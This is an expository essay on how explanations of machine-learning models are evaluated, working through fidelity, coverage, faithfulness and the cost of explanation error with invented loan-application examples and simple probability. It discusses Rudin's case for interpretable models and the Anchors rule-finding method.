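# Evaluating explanations of AI models for their users: fidelity, coverage and tolerance for error

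## What an explanation of a model is, and what fidelity and coverage measure

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. Demand for it comes from settings where an output can change somebody's life. Lenders use models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and the US justice system uses computed risk scores in bail and parole decisions. Often none of the people involved can follow how the model gets from input to output. Such a model is called a black box, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons a model may be one: its function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a company may keep it secret.

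An explanation is something simpler than the model that a person reads in place of it or alongside it. Because it is simpler, it can be wrong about the model, so researchers score it. Fidelity measures how often the explanation agrees with the model, and coverage measures how many cases the explanation applies to. Fidelity gets far more attention than coverage. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, of which 18 directly measure some version of fidelity and 2 measure coverage.

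Neither fidelity nor coverage measures how an explanation affects its user's decisions. An explanation can score well on both and still fail to help a loan officer decide on an application, or lead her to the wrong decision.

### Three forms of explanation for one loan model

Suppose a lender runs a model that reads about forty entries on an application form and outputs "approve" or "deny". The staff cannot follow how it decides, so the lender buys explanations, which could take several forms.

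A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the black box. A global surrogate imitates it for all inputs, while a local surrogate does so only near a single input. The lender's global surrogate might be a rule that denies anyone with two or more late payments in the past year and approves everyone else. Staff can apply this rule to any applicant by hand.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. If the model gives one applicant a 0.70 probability of denial, against an average of 0.35, an attribution might divide the difference into +0.25 for late payments, +0.15 for debt and −0.05 for income. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes two common methods for calculating these numbers. LIME queries the model at points near the input, fits a small local surrogate model to the outputs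 and takes the numbers from the surrogate. SHAP uses game theory, treating the features as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as the payoff to divide among them.

An if-then rule pairs a condition with the output that the model gives when the condition holds. For example, if an applicant has two or more late payments and debts above 40% of income, the lender's model denies the application. The rule doesn't indicate what the model will do for an applicant who doesn't meet the condition. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a system that finds such rules and describes them as local "sufficient" conditions for a prediction.

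Rudin stresses that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works. For example, "late payments push towards denial" describes the lender's model, and it could be true even if late payers went on to repay every loan.

### Fidelity on ten applications

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, give a definition that fits surrogates directly. Write $B(x)$ for the black box's output on input $x$ and $E(x)$ for the output that the explanation implies. Their relative error is

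$$L(E,B) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\ell(E(x),B(x))\right]$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement. The simplest penalty is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. $L(E,B)$ is then the explanation error, the share of cases in which explanation and model disagree, and fidelity is $1 - L(E,B)$.

Here are ten invented loan applications. The values in the last column are assumed, because a real lender rarely learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

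| Applicant | Debt as share of income | Late payments | Model | Surrogate | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0 | approve | approve | yes |
| 2 | 49% | 0 | approve | approve | yes |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | approve | approve | no |
| 4 | 18% | 0 | approve | approve | yes |
| 5 | 46% | 1 | approve | approve | yes |
| 6 | 52% | 0 | deny | approve | yes |
| 7 | 48% | 3 | deny | deny | no |
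| 8 | 20% | 2 | approve | deny | yes |
| 9 | 45% | 2 | deny | deny | no |
| 10 | 44% | 2 | deny | deny | yes |

Surrogate and model differ on applicants 6 and 8. So $L(E,B) = 2/10 = 0.2$, and fidelity is 0.8.

That number depends on the pool of applicants as well as on the surrogate and the model, because the expectation is taken over $p(x)$. If half of the lender's customers looked like applicant 8, and the other nine types kept their relative shares, the same surrogate and model would agree only about 44% of the time.

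The formula also requires the explanation to produce an output. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a list of attributions does not by itself provide a way to predict anything. A common workaround is to keep the highest-ranked features, set the others to a reference value and run the model on the result. Perturbation scores for attributions use similar changes to the input.

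### Coverage and precision on the same ten

The lender's if-then rule (two or more late payments and debts above 40%) applies to applicants 7, 9 and 10, so its coverage is 3/10, or 0.3. Precision is the share of covered inputs on which the model does what the explanation implies. The model denies all three applicants, so precision is 1.0.

If the lender drops the debt condition, the rule also covers applicant 8, whom the model approved. Coverage rises to 0.4 and precision falls to 0.75. The surrogate gives an output for everybody, so its coverage is 1.0. The original rule's precision of 1.0 doesn't make it better than the surrogate, whose fidelity is 0.8, because the precision is an average over three people and the fidelity is an average over ten.

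The model denied Applicant 6, but an employee could not use either explanation to tell her why. The rule, which has perfect precision, does not apply to her, and the surrogate, which has full coverage, implies that the model approved her.

Coverage in this sense matches what Lakkaraju and Bastani call cover, the number of instances in a dataset that satisfy some rule. Others use the word differently. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, use it to mean whether a method returns an explanation for every case that someone wants explained.

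### Explanation, model and truth

The table contains three comparisons that people often run together.

Fidelity measures how often the explanation, here a surrogate, agrees with the model. In this example it is 0.8. Accuracy measures how often the model matches the truth. The model approved applicant 3, who would not repay, and denied applicants 6 and 10, who would, so its error rate is 0.3. The surrogate is wrong about applicants 3, 8 and 10, so its error rate against the truth is also 0.3.

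The surrogate and the model are each right about seven people, but not the same seven. A lender who tested the surrogate against repayment records would find it exactly as accurate as the model and might conclude that it describes the model well, even though the two disagree on one applicant in five. Each of the three rates limits what the others can be, but none can be used in place of another.

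Fidelity does not measure whether the model's decisions are correct. For applicant 10, the explanation matches the model, but the model's decision is wrong. For applicant 6, the surrogate fails to match the model's decision but correctly predicts the woman's outcome. Precision does not measure correctness either, since the if-then rule scores 1.0 even though one of the three people it covers would have repaid.

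Phillips and colleagues also distinguish "decision accuracy" (whether the system's judgment is correct) from "explanation accuracy" (whether the explanation describes how the system reached it). Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) compared 15 earlier surveys in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* and added the user as another thing to assess. They hold that an explanation's quality depends on all of these together, though evaluators still have to keep them distinct.

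### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Agreement on outputs doesn't show that an explanation includes the right factors. Suppose the lender's model ignores late payments and uses a credit-bureau score that tends to fall when people pay late. Every entry in the table could stay the same, so fidelity would still be 0.8, even though the surrogate uses a factor that the model doesn't. Rudin points out more generally that an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. Faithfulness is the separate property of giving the factors the model actually used.

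Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers on language models to keep the criteria for a good explanation distinct and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

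An explanation can be faithful to the model but implausible to its user, or the reverse. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, gives the example of a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background looks absurd to a radiologist, but it is correct about the classifier. The opposite case is more dangerous. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation invites overtrust where the stakes are highest.

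Inspecting an explanation more closely does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues note that when a heatmap over an image looks odd, people cannot confidently tell whether the explanation method or the model failed. A sensible-looking heatmap is also ambiguous, because a bad method applied to a bad model can produce one.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as a match with the model's "true reasoning", which is faithfulness in the sense above. Löfström and colleagues group fidelity and faithfulness under a single criterion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat fidelity and completeness as synonyms for faithfulness, and Subhash and colleagues report that different works call the same property robustness, stability or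 even fidelity. Plausibility also has more than one meaning. *Evaluating Explainability* uses it to mean alignment with domain knowledge or ground truth, which an expert could check, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean that an explanation convinces people.

Here, fidelity means agreement between outputs, faithfulness means reporting the factors the model used, and plausibility means being convincing. When a paper reports a fidelity of 0.95, the first thing to look up is what was compared with what.

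### What people do with explanations

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that researchers often developed explanation algorithms with no specific use in mind, or mainly to help developers inspect their own models. Later work tried to list the uses of explanations. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) lists six: improving a model, assessing its capability, supporting decisions, adapting how one controls the system, learning about a domain and auditing. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) adds contesting a decision, and notes that people other than the person affected may also want to do this.

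Five uses cover most of this ground, and a different kind of explanation error does the damage in each.

- Relying on one output or overriding it: a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence needs the explanation to be right for this patient, and an error here can lead her to rely on the wrong grounds, however good the average.
- Contesting a decision: a false reason does the harm, because a rejected applicant then disputes or repairs something that had no bearing on the output.
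- Auditing a model before deployment: an omission is worst, above all when the missing feature is one that the model should not use.
- Debugging: an explanation that blames the wrong feature hides the source of the fault and sends the developer off to repair something else.
- Learning about the world: a scientist can weed out a spurious factor with domain knowledge, so the costly error is a real factor that the explanation leaves out.

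The examples of the clinician and the developer come from Shanklin and colleagues. The contrast between false and missing factors comes from Subhash and colleagues, who compare a loan applicant with a researcher studying protein interactions. The researcher also needs the model to be accurate, because a perfectly faithful explanation of a model that is wrong about proteins would teach her something false about them, whereas the developer wants a faithful explanation of a faulty model.

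The appropriate form of explanation also depends on its use. Lakkaraju and Bastani say local explanations suit settings where a person reviews every decision, while global ones suit validating a model before it starts making decisions without human involvement.

Research has not covered these uses evenly. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found decision support in 50 of 82 papers and learning about a domain in 9. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) found only a few papers that proposed contestation as a goal for explanations, even though the subject of an automated decision may have no other use for an explanation.

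### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Four Principles* report in September 2021, after a public workshop and a comment period. Phillips and colleagues accept in it that some AI systems may need no explanation. For those that do, they propose:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand what it supplies.
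- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A system could satisfy the first two principles with a readable explanation that has nothing to do with how it works, which is why accuracy is a separate principle. Phillips and colleagues write that an explanation has to be both meaningful and accurate to be useful. An explanation that meets both conditions may still not improve anybody's decisions, and only experiments with people can show whether it does.

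The two requirements can also conflict, because an explanation short enough to follow easily may leave out a great deal, and adding the detail needed to describe the system correctly may lose most readers. The report's example is a tornado alert, which gives an instruction to act and a two-word reason. By some metrics the alert would score poorly on accuracy, since it omits why forecasters issued the warning, but its brevity is appropriate because many different people have to understand it and act quickly.

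Knowledge limits, which concern the inputs the model itself should operate on, are easy to confuse with coverage, which concerns the inputs an explanation applies to. In the report's example of knowledge limits, a bird species classifier that receives a picture of an apple should indicate that it found no bird. The lender's if-then rule has a coverage of 0.3 even if all ten applicants are within the model's knowledge limits.

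NIST leaves the choice of accuracy metric flexible, and the research literature offers little guidance on what score is good enough. Löfström and colleagues looked for thresholds of acceptable quality in the 15 surveys they reviewed and found none. Three years later, Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed many more metrics and reported that few had a clear threshold for a good explanation.

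## How explanation error combines with model error

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin in effect requires perfect fidelity. She argues that an explanation simpler than the black box must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time, so she concludes that users cannot trust the explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box.

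*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) still treats Rudin's paper as the most prominent attack on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model is trained. Some steps of Rudin's argument are stronger than others.

### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation must differ from the model on at least one input if its Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

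The theorem guarantees only one such input, which may never turn up in practice. The theorem also concerns the function that the model computes, which can be much simpler than the model looks. A network with a million weights might compute something that fits in a few lines. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives an algorithm that converts a neural network with categorical inputs into a list of if-then rules, and shows that the list gives the same output as the network on any input. If the list is short, Rudin's reply is that the lender should use it instead of the network. But a list of thousands of rules is too long for anyone to read. So her claim still holds for models that compute something complicated, which are the ones people most need explained.

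Her 90% is also realistic. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a decision tree three levels deep to imitate a more complex income classifier, and reports a fidelity of 0.921 on held-out data. Deeper trees would agree with the classifier more often but produce more complex rules. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) treats LIME explanations as rules on three credit datasets and counts false positives, meaning cases that fit the explanation but don't get the output it implies. The rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%.

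### Does a 10% error destroy trust?

Rudin then demands certainty. "If we cannot know for certain whether our explanation is correct", she writes, we cannot know whether to trust it. The same standard would rule out trusting the interpretable models she recommends, because they also make wrong predictions and nobody knows for certain which ones. Yet she doesn't conclude that judges should ignore those models. People use sources that are right nine times in ten when an error would do little enough harm.

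Her argument is stronger when the user doesn't know which tenth is wrong. The lender's staff can find out whether the surrogate and the model disagree on an application by running both, and for applicant 6 in the table of ten they would see different outputs. People who read the surrogate in place of the model, such as an auditor studying the rule or an applicant wondering whether to reapply, can't see the disagreement. Comparing outputs also doesn't reveal cases where they match but the model used different features.

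To flag the less visible failures, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, trained a "rejector", a model that withholds a prediction when its explanation looks poor. They counted an explanation as good only if it passed tests of faithfulness, stability and plausibility, and they used simulated human judgments to test plausibility. They evaluated the rejector by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.67 on a synthetic breast cancer dataset to 0.99 on recidivism data, and was lowest on the two medical datasets. The task was somewhat easier because the rejector's inputs included the faithfulness and stability scores that were also used to label the explanations.

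The model's own confidence was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. On a sleep-monitoring dataset it scored 0.24, well below guessing, so the worse explanations tended to come with the more confident predictions. A clinician who checked explanations less carefully when the model was confident would have been less careful where the explanations tended to be worse.

*Selective Explanations* (2024) instead runs a fast explainer first, detects inputs whose explanations are probably poor, and uses more computation on those. Both approaches weaken Rudin's argument but don't refute it, because an imperfect detector still misses some wrong explanations, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* cites work showing that auditing local explanations afterwards is hard.

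Philosophers have instead replied that a false description can still produce understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that post-hoc explanations compute something different from the model and sometimes disagree with it. He denies that this makes them worthless, and compares them mainly to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they never interacted. The law is false, but its predictions are close enough in many circumstances, and physicists know roughly when they are not. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise answers Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" by pointing out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth.

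The comparison helps only when users know the limits of the explanation as physicists know the limits of the gas law. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) requires users to stay aware of where and how an explanation departs from the model. A single fidelity score isn't enough for this, because a loan officer can learn from a score of 0.9 how often the surrogate departs from the model, but not where. Fleisher himself also excludes an important case. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, this must be what drove the decision, so a useful idealization is not enough.

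A 10% error is easier to tolerate in other uses. A developer who gets a wrong lead from an explanation may lose an afternoon testing it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still accepts such explanations for debugging, for scientific discovery and wherever all parties share a goal. Rudin herself describes a network that was relying on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which reflected the equipment used rather than the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. A radiologist would need the explanation to be right about that word to notice the problem, but errors elsewhere would hardly matter.

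Rudin's conclusion about the black box is the weakest part of the argument. A wrong explanation isn't evidence that the model's output is wrong, and a hospital may have other grounds for trusting the model, such as its record on past patients. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) suggests that clinicians combine explanations with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. It adds that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgments, and people rely on those explanations anyway. Rudin does establish that an unreliable explanation cannot justify trusting a model when there are no other grounds for trusting it.

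### An interpretable model has no explanation error

Rudin proposes instead using a model that people can read directly. If the lender's model were itself the rule "deny anyone with two or more late payments", the rule would match every decision and give the real reason for it, because the rule would have produced the decision. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore say that such models have full fidelity and that surrogates do not.

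Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm found a three-rule model that uses only age, sex and number of past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%.

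Models with fewer inputs are also less exposed to data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. With three entries, the share would be about 3%.

*No silver bullet* shows that the explanations people find by inspecting an interpretable model can contain many redundant features, and recommends computing minimal explanations instead. Interpretable models are also sometimes less accurate than black boxes. *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on quantitative medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five variables with a clear rationale and catches 75% of arrests, while the other uses hundreds in opaque combinations and catches 85%. The essay suggests that such gaps often come from too little investment in the interpretable model,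 but acknowledges that the dilemma would remain if the gap persisted despite every effort to close it. A hospital that chose the opaque model would then have to deal with both the model's error rate and the error rate of its explanations.

### How the two error rates add up

The formulas below follow from elementary probability and come from no published study, and the numbers are invented.

Here the model chooses between two outputs, such as approve and deny. As before, $B$ is the model's output and $E$ is the output the explanation implies. The right answer is $T$, the model error rate is $m = P(B \neq T)$, and the explanation error is $d = P(E \neq B)$. The joint share $j$ is the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the explanation implies a different output from the model's.

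With only two possible outputs, an explanation that disagrees with a wrong model must be right about the truth. So the explanation is wrong about the truth in just two situations: the model is wrong and the explanation agrees with it (share $m - j$), or the model is right and the explanation disagrees with it (share $d - j$). Adding them gives

$$P(E \neq T) = m + d - 2j$$

In the table of ten applicants, $m = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$. Only applicant 6 belongs to both groups, so $j = 0.1$. The formula gives 0.3, which matches the surrogate's three errors out of ten.

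If a model has an error rate $m$ of 5% and an explanation has an error $d$ of 10%, the overlap $j$ can be anything from 0 to 5%, so the explanation is wrong about the truth in between 5% and 15% of cases. If the two kinds of error were independent, $j$ would be 0.5% and the explanation would be wrong in 14% of cases. Knowing $m$ and $d$ therefore isn't enough to determine how often a person who acts on the explanation will be wrong.

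The low end of that range is good for somebody who only wants correct predictions, but it is the worst possible outcome for somebody who wants to find the model's mistakes. The explanation reaches 5% by disagreeing with the model on every mistake the model makes, so it describes a better model than the lender has. A developer who picks among equally faithful surrogates by their accuracy against repayment records will favour the ones that reveal the fewest of the model's mistakes.

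### Fidelity on the model's mistakes

An auditor looking for wrong decisions needs the explanation to match the model where the model is wrong. Fidelity on those cases is $1 - j/m$. It is lowest when as many disagreements as possible fall on mistakes, and since $j$ cannot exceed either $d$ or $m$, the lowest possible value is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{m}\right)$$

To guarantee 90% fidelity on mistakes, $d$ can be at most a tenth of $m$.

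| Model error rate | Lowest possible fidelity on mistakes when $d$ = 10% | Largest $d$ that guarantees 90% on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 30% | 67% | 3% |

A more accurate model needs a more exact explanation to keep the same guarantee. Among 10,000 applications, a model with a 30% error rate makes 3,000 mistakes. If the explanation disagrees with the model on 300 applications, those disagreements can include at most a tenth of the mistakes. A model with a 2% error rate makes only 200 mistakes, and 300 disagreements could include all of them. To guarantee that they include at most a tenth, the explanation can disagree with the model on no more than 20 applications.

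A disagreement between the surrogate and the model can hide the model's mistake, as it does for Applicant 6. The model wrongly denies her but the surrogate approves her, so an auditor who reads only the surrogate sees no sign that the model would deny someone like her, and he passes the model. If he had run both on her application, the disagreement would have suggested an error. But he would then be using the surrogate as a second opinion on her application rather than as an explanation of the model.

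These figures are worst cases. An explanation with 90% fidelity overall would also have 90% fidelity on the model's mistakes if it disagreed with the model equally often on mistakes and on other cases, but I would not assume that it does.

 A simple surrogate keeps the model's broad pattern and drops the exceptions, and a model's mistakes may well sit among the exceptions.

With labelled test data, a lender can measure how often the explanation agrees with the model on the cases the model got wrong. But an accurate model makes few mistakes, so this estimate is imprecise. A test set of 2,000 cases with a 2% error rate contains only 40 mistakes, and a fidelity of 90% measured on 40 cases has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Lenders also seldom have outcomes for the applicants they reject, so they can check the explanation on wrong approvals but hardly ever on wrong denials.

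### A useless explanation with 95% fidelity

Suppose a model approves 95% of applicants. The explanation that it approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals.

A useful rule can have lower fidelity than one that always gives the same answer. Suppose a model approves 950 of 1,000 applicants and denies 50, and a rule based on late payments matches it on 912 of the approvals and 30 of the denials. The rule's fidelity is 94.2%, while "always approve" scores 95%, so a lender who picks the higher score would choose "always approve". Scoring each output separately prevents this, because "always approve" gets 100% on approvals but 0% on denials, while the rule gets 96% and 60%.

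*DeforestVis* (2023) presents a tool for building surrogates out of one-question decision trees. It scores the surrogates by their overall fidelity, but warns that such measures may be inadequate when the data are imbalanced or some errors are more serious than others. Both conditions usually hold in credit, where the people most likely to ask for an explanation are in the smaller group.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

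The same thing can happen when the output is a number. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well a linear surrogate $g$ reproduces the outputs of a neural network $f$:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

This is $R^2$ with the network's outputs in place of the true values. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network exactly.

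On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. Eshbaugh also compared each model's predictions with the actual costs. The network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67. So a person who wanted to learn what drives insurance costs would have done better to fit a simple model to the data than to read the surrogate.

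The explanation's fidelity of 0.92 left 8% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained. The network's $R^2$ was only nine points higher than the simple model's, so the unexplained variation could include most of the network's advantage.

Numerical errors can also combine worse than yes-or-no errors do. For true cost $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)(f-g)]$$

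The last term corresponds to $-2j$ in the two-class case, except that it can be positive. As a share of the variation in costs, the surrogate's error is 0.33 and the network's is 0.13. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the costs do, and all the scores come from the same cases, the explanation error contributes about 0.08, leaving roughly 0.12 for the last term. This breakdown is a rough calculation from Eshbaugh's figures and does not appear in the paper. The positive last term means that the surrogate tended to deviate from the network in the same direction as the network deviated from the true costs.

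Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the extremes. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle range but better among the highest-income homes. Fidelity did not reflect this difference, since it was about 0.65 in both groups.

These small experiments with linear surrogates show what goes wrong when a reader takes fidelity to a model as evidence about the world. They don't show that the surrogates described the networks badly. Some researchers now explicitly guard against misreading fidelity in this way. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), which fits surrogates to a model that grades student writing, also uses $R^2$ and specifies that a higher value means a closer match to the model's scores, not to the scores people gave.

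### Average error and worst-case error

Every figure so far is an average. Rao also defines the worst-case error, the largest disagreement between explanation and model on any possible input. The average cannot exceed the worst case, so a limit on the worst case also limits the average. A low average, however, does not rule out a large error for a particular person.

Worst-case error is not very informative for approve-or-deny outputs, because a single disagreement puts it at its maximum. It is useful when outputs are graded, such as probabilities. Suppose a surrogate misses the model's probability of default by 0.01 for 99% of applicants and by 0.60 for the rest. The average error is only about 0.016, but one applicant in a hundred gets an explanation of a score that is 0.60 away from the one the model gave her.

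Rao recommends the average when an explanation has to be accurate across the inputs people actually meet, and the worst case for safety-critical systems that need a guarantee on every input. Testing can estimate the average but cannot establish the worst case. If 1,000 random test cases produce no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be about 0.3%, which is too high to give the 90% guarantee for a model with a 2% error rate. A guarantee for every input requires analysing the model itself, as Lal and Mithal do when they derive rules from a network's weights.

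### When an imperfect explanation is worth showing

Whether 90% is good enough depends on what a wrong explanation costs. The rule below is again elementary arithmetic with invented numbers.

Let a right explanation bring its user a gain $b$, and let a wrong one that she believes cost her $c$. With fidelity $F$ as the chance that the explanation is right, showing it does more good than harm if $Fb > (1-F)c$, which rearranges to

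$$F > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong explanation does as much harm as a right one does good, an explanation is worth showing when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95%, and at 99 times it is 99%. Rudin's 90% is the break-even point when the harm is nine times the benefit. Her verdict is then easy to accept for a parole hearing but hard to accept for a film recommendation, though the actual harm is difficult to measure in either case.

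Users may also catch and discard some of the wrong explanations. If they discard a share $q$ of them without loss, only the remaining share $1-q$ causes harm, and the threshold falls to $(1-q)c/(b+(1-q)c)$.

| Cost of a believed wrong explanation | Users catch none | Users catch half | Users catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = b$ | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| $c = 19b$ | 95% | 90% | 66% |
| $c = 99b$ | 99% | 98% | 91% |

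Catching half of the wrong explanations helps little when the stakes are high. The table also assumes that users never discard a right explanation. If they discard right and wrong ones at the same rate, the fidelity they need goes back to $c/(b+c)$. Telling users to be sceptical of all explanations therefore lowers this threshold only if it also makes them better at telling wrong explanations from right ones.

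The $F$ in the rule has to be the fidelity on the cases where people use the explanation. For a refused applicant, those cases are refusals, and for an auditor looking for errors, they are the model's mistakes. The explanation "always approve" passes a 90% threshold on overall fidelity, but its fidelity on refusals is zero.

The rule compares showing an explanation with showing none, but Rudin's interpretable model is a third option. It provides the gain $b$ every time, so its advantage over a black box whose explanations are right with probability $F$ is $(1-F)(b+c)$ per case. The lender has to weigh this advantage against any loss of accuracy. If $F = 0.9$ and $c = 4b$, the advantage is $0.5b$. If a wrong decision causes a loss of $100b$, the interpretable model is then the better choice as long as its error rate is less than 0.5 percentage points above the black box's. If the loss is only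 $10b$, the limit is 5 points.

When the two models are equally accurate, as Rudin reports for COMPAS and the three-rule model, the interpretable one is the better choice at any fidelity below 100%. In the intensive-care example, a missed arrest can be fatal, and the opaque model would probably be the better choice even with poor explanations. The case for the interpretable model therefore depends much more on the accuracy gap in a given application than on whether explanations are right 90% or 95% of the time.

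## Coverage: where an explanation applies, and whether users can tell

The break-even rule for showing an explanation depends on the explanation's fidelity in the cases where people use it. Users choose those cases, and they may apply an explanation to cases it doesn't fit. Coverage is meant to describe where an explanation applies, but researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

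Two meanings of coverage have already come up: the share of inputs that meet a rule's condition, and whether every output that somebody wants explained gets an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues prefer the second, because they think the first mostly separates global methods from local ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, use a third meaning, which is how often humans think they can predict the model's behaviour.

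The lender's if-then rule (two or more late payments and debts above 40% of income lead to denial) has a different coverage under each meaning of the term. It covers 0.3 of the inputs in the table of ten. It explains three of the model's four denials, or 0.75 of them. Suppose a new employee reads the rule and wrongly infers that anyone with fewer than two late payments gets approved. She thinks she can predict the model for everyone except applicant 8, who has the late payments but not the debts. Her perceived coverage is 0.9, but she is wrong about applicant 6.

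The lender could explain all four denials by adding a second rule that lists every entry on applicant 6's form. This rule would have perfect precision, but it would probably never apply to anyone else.

Feature attributions make the employee's kind of mistake easier, because they include no conditions for when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive influence. That is right for this sentence, but a reader who applied it to "not good" would expect the wrong output.

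### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors, the rule-finding system that the same researchers published in 2018, puts the limits of an explanation into the explanation itself. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain and $A$ a rule that $x$ satisfies, with $A(z) = 1$ when another input $z$ satisfies it too. The system creates altered copies of $x$ from a distribution $D$. For a loan application, it keeps the entries that the rule mentions and takes the others from a random row of the data. Precision and coverage are then

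$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}[A(z)]$$

and the aim is to find the rule with the largest coverage among those that satisfy

$$P(\mathrm{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1-\delta$$

The paper sets $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and form candidates by adding one condition that $x$ meets.
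2. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered copies. To save queries, sample mainly from the candidates that are still competing for the top places, and stop when the remaining uncertainty is small.
3. Check the best candidates against the threshold, sampling further until each is confidently above or below 0.95.
4. Keep the best ten candidates, add another condition to each and repeat. Once a rule passes, continue only with candidates that cover more than it does, because extra conditions can never widen a rule. Return the widest rule that passed.

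The model denied applicant 9, for example. The empty rule has a precision of 4/10, since the model denies four of the ten applicants. Adding "two or more late payments" raises precision to 3/4, and adding "debts above 40%" instead raises it to 4/6. With both conditions, precision is 3/3, but three cases are far too few to pass the test. By the usual binomial calculation, it takes 59 samples with no disagreements to be 95% confident that precision is above 95%.

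The search always ends because a rule that fixes every entry passes automatically. The guarantee covers the altered copies, which may not resemble real applicants. It carried over fairly well to held-out data from three datasets, with three models each, where average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%.

Software doesn't always run the search as described. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that the default code for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation. Shorter rules tend to cover more but aren't guaranteed to. When the model's prediction is easy, several rules may pass and the code picks one at random, so two people who ask about the same output can get different reasons.

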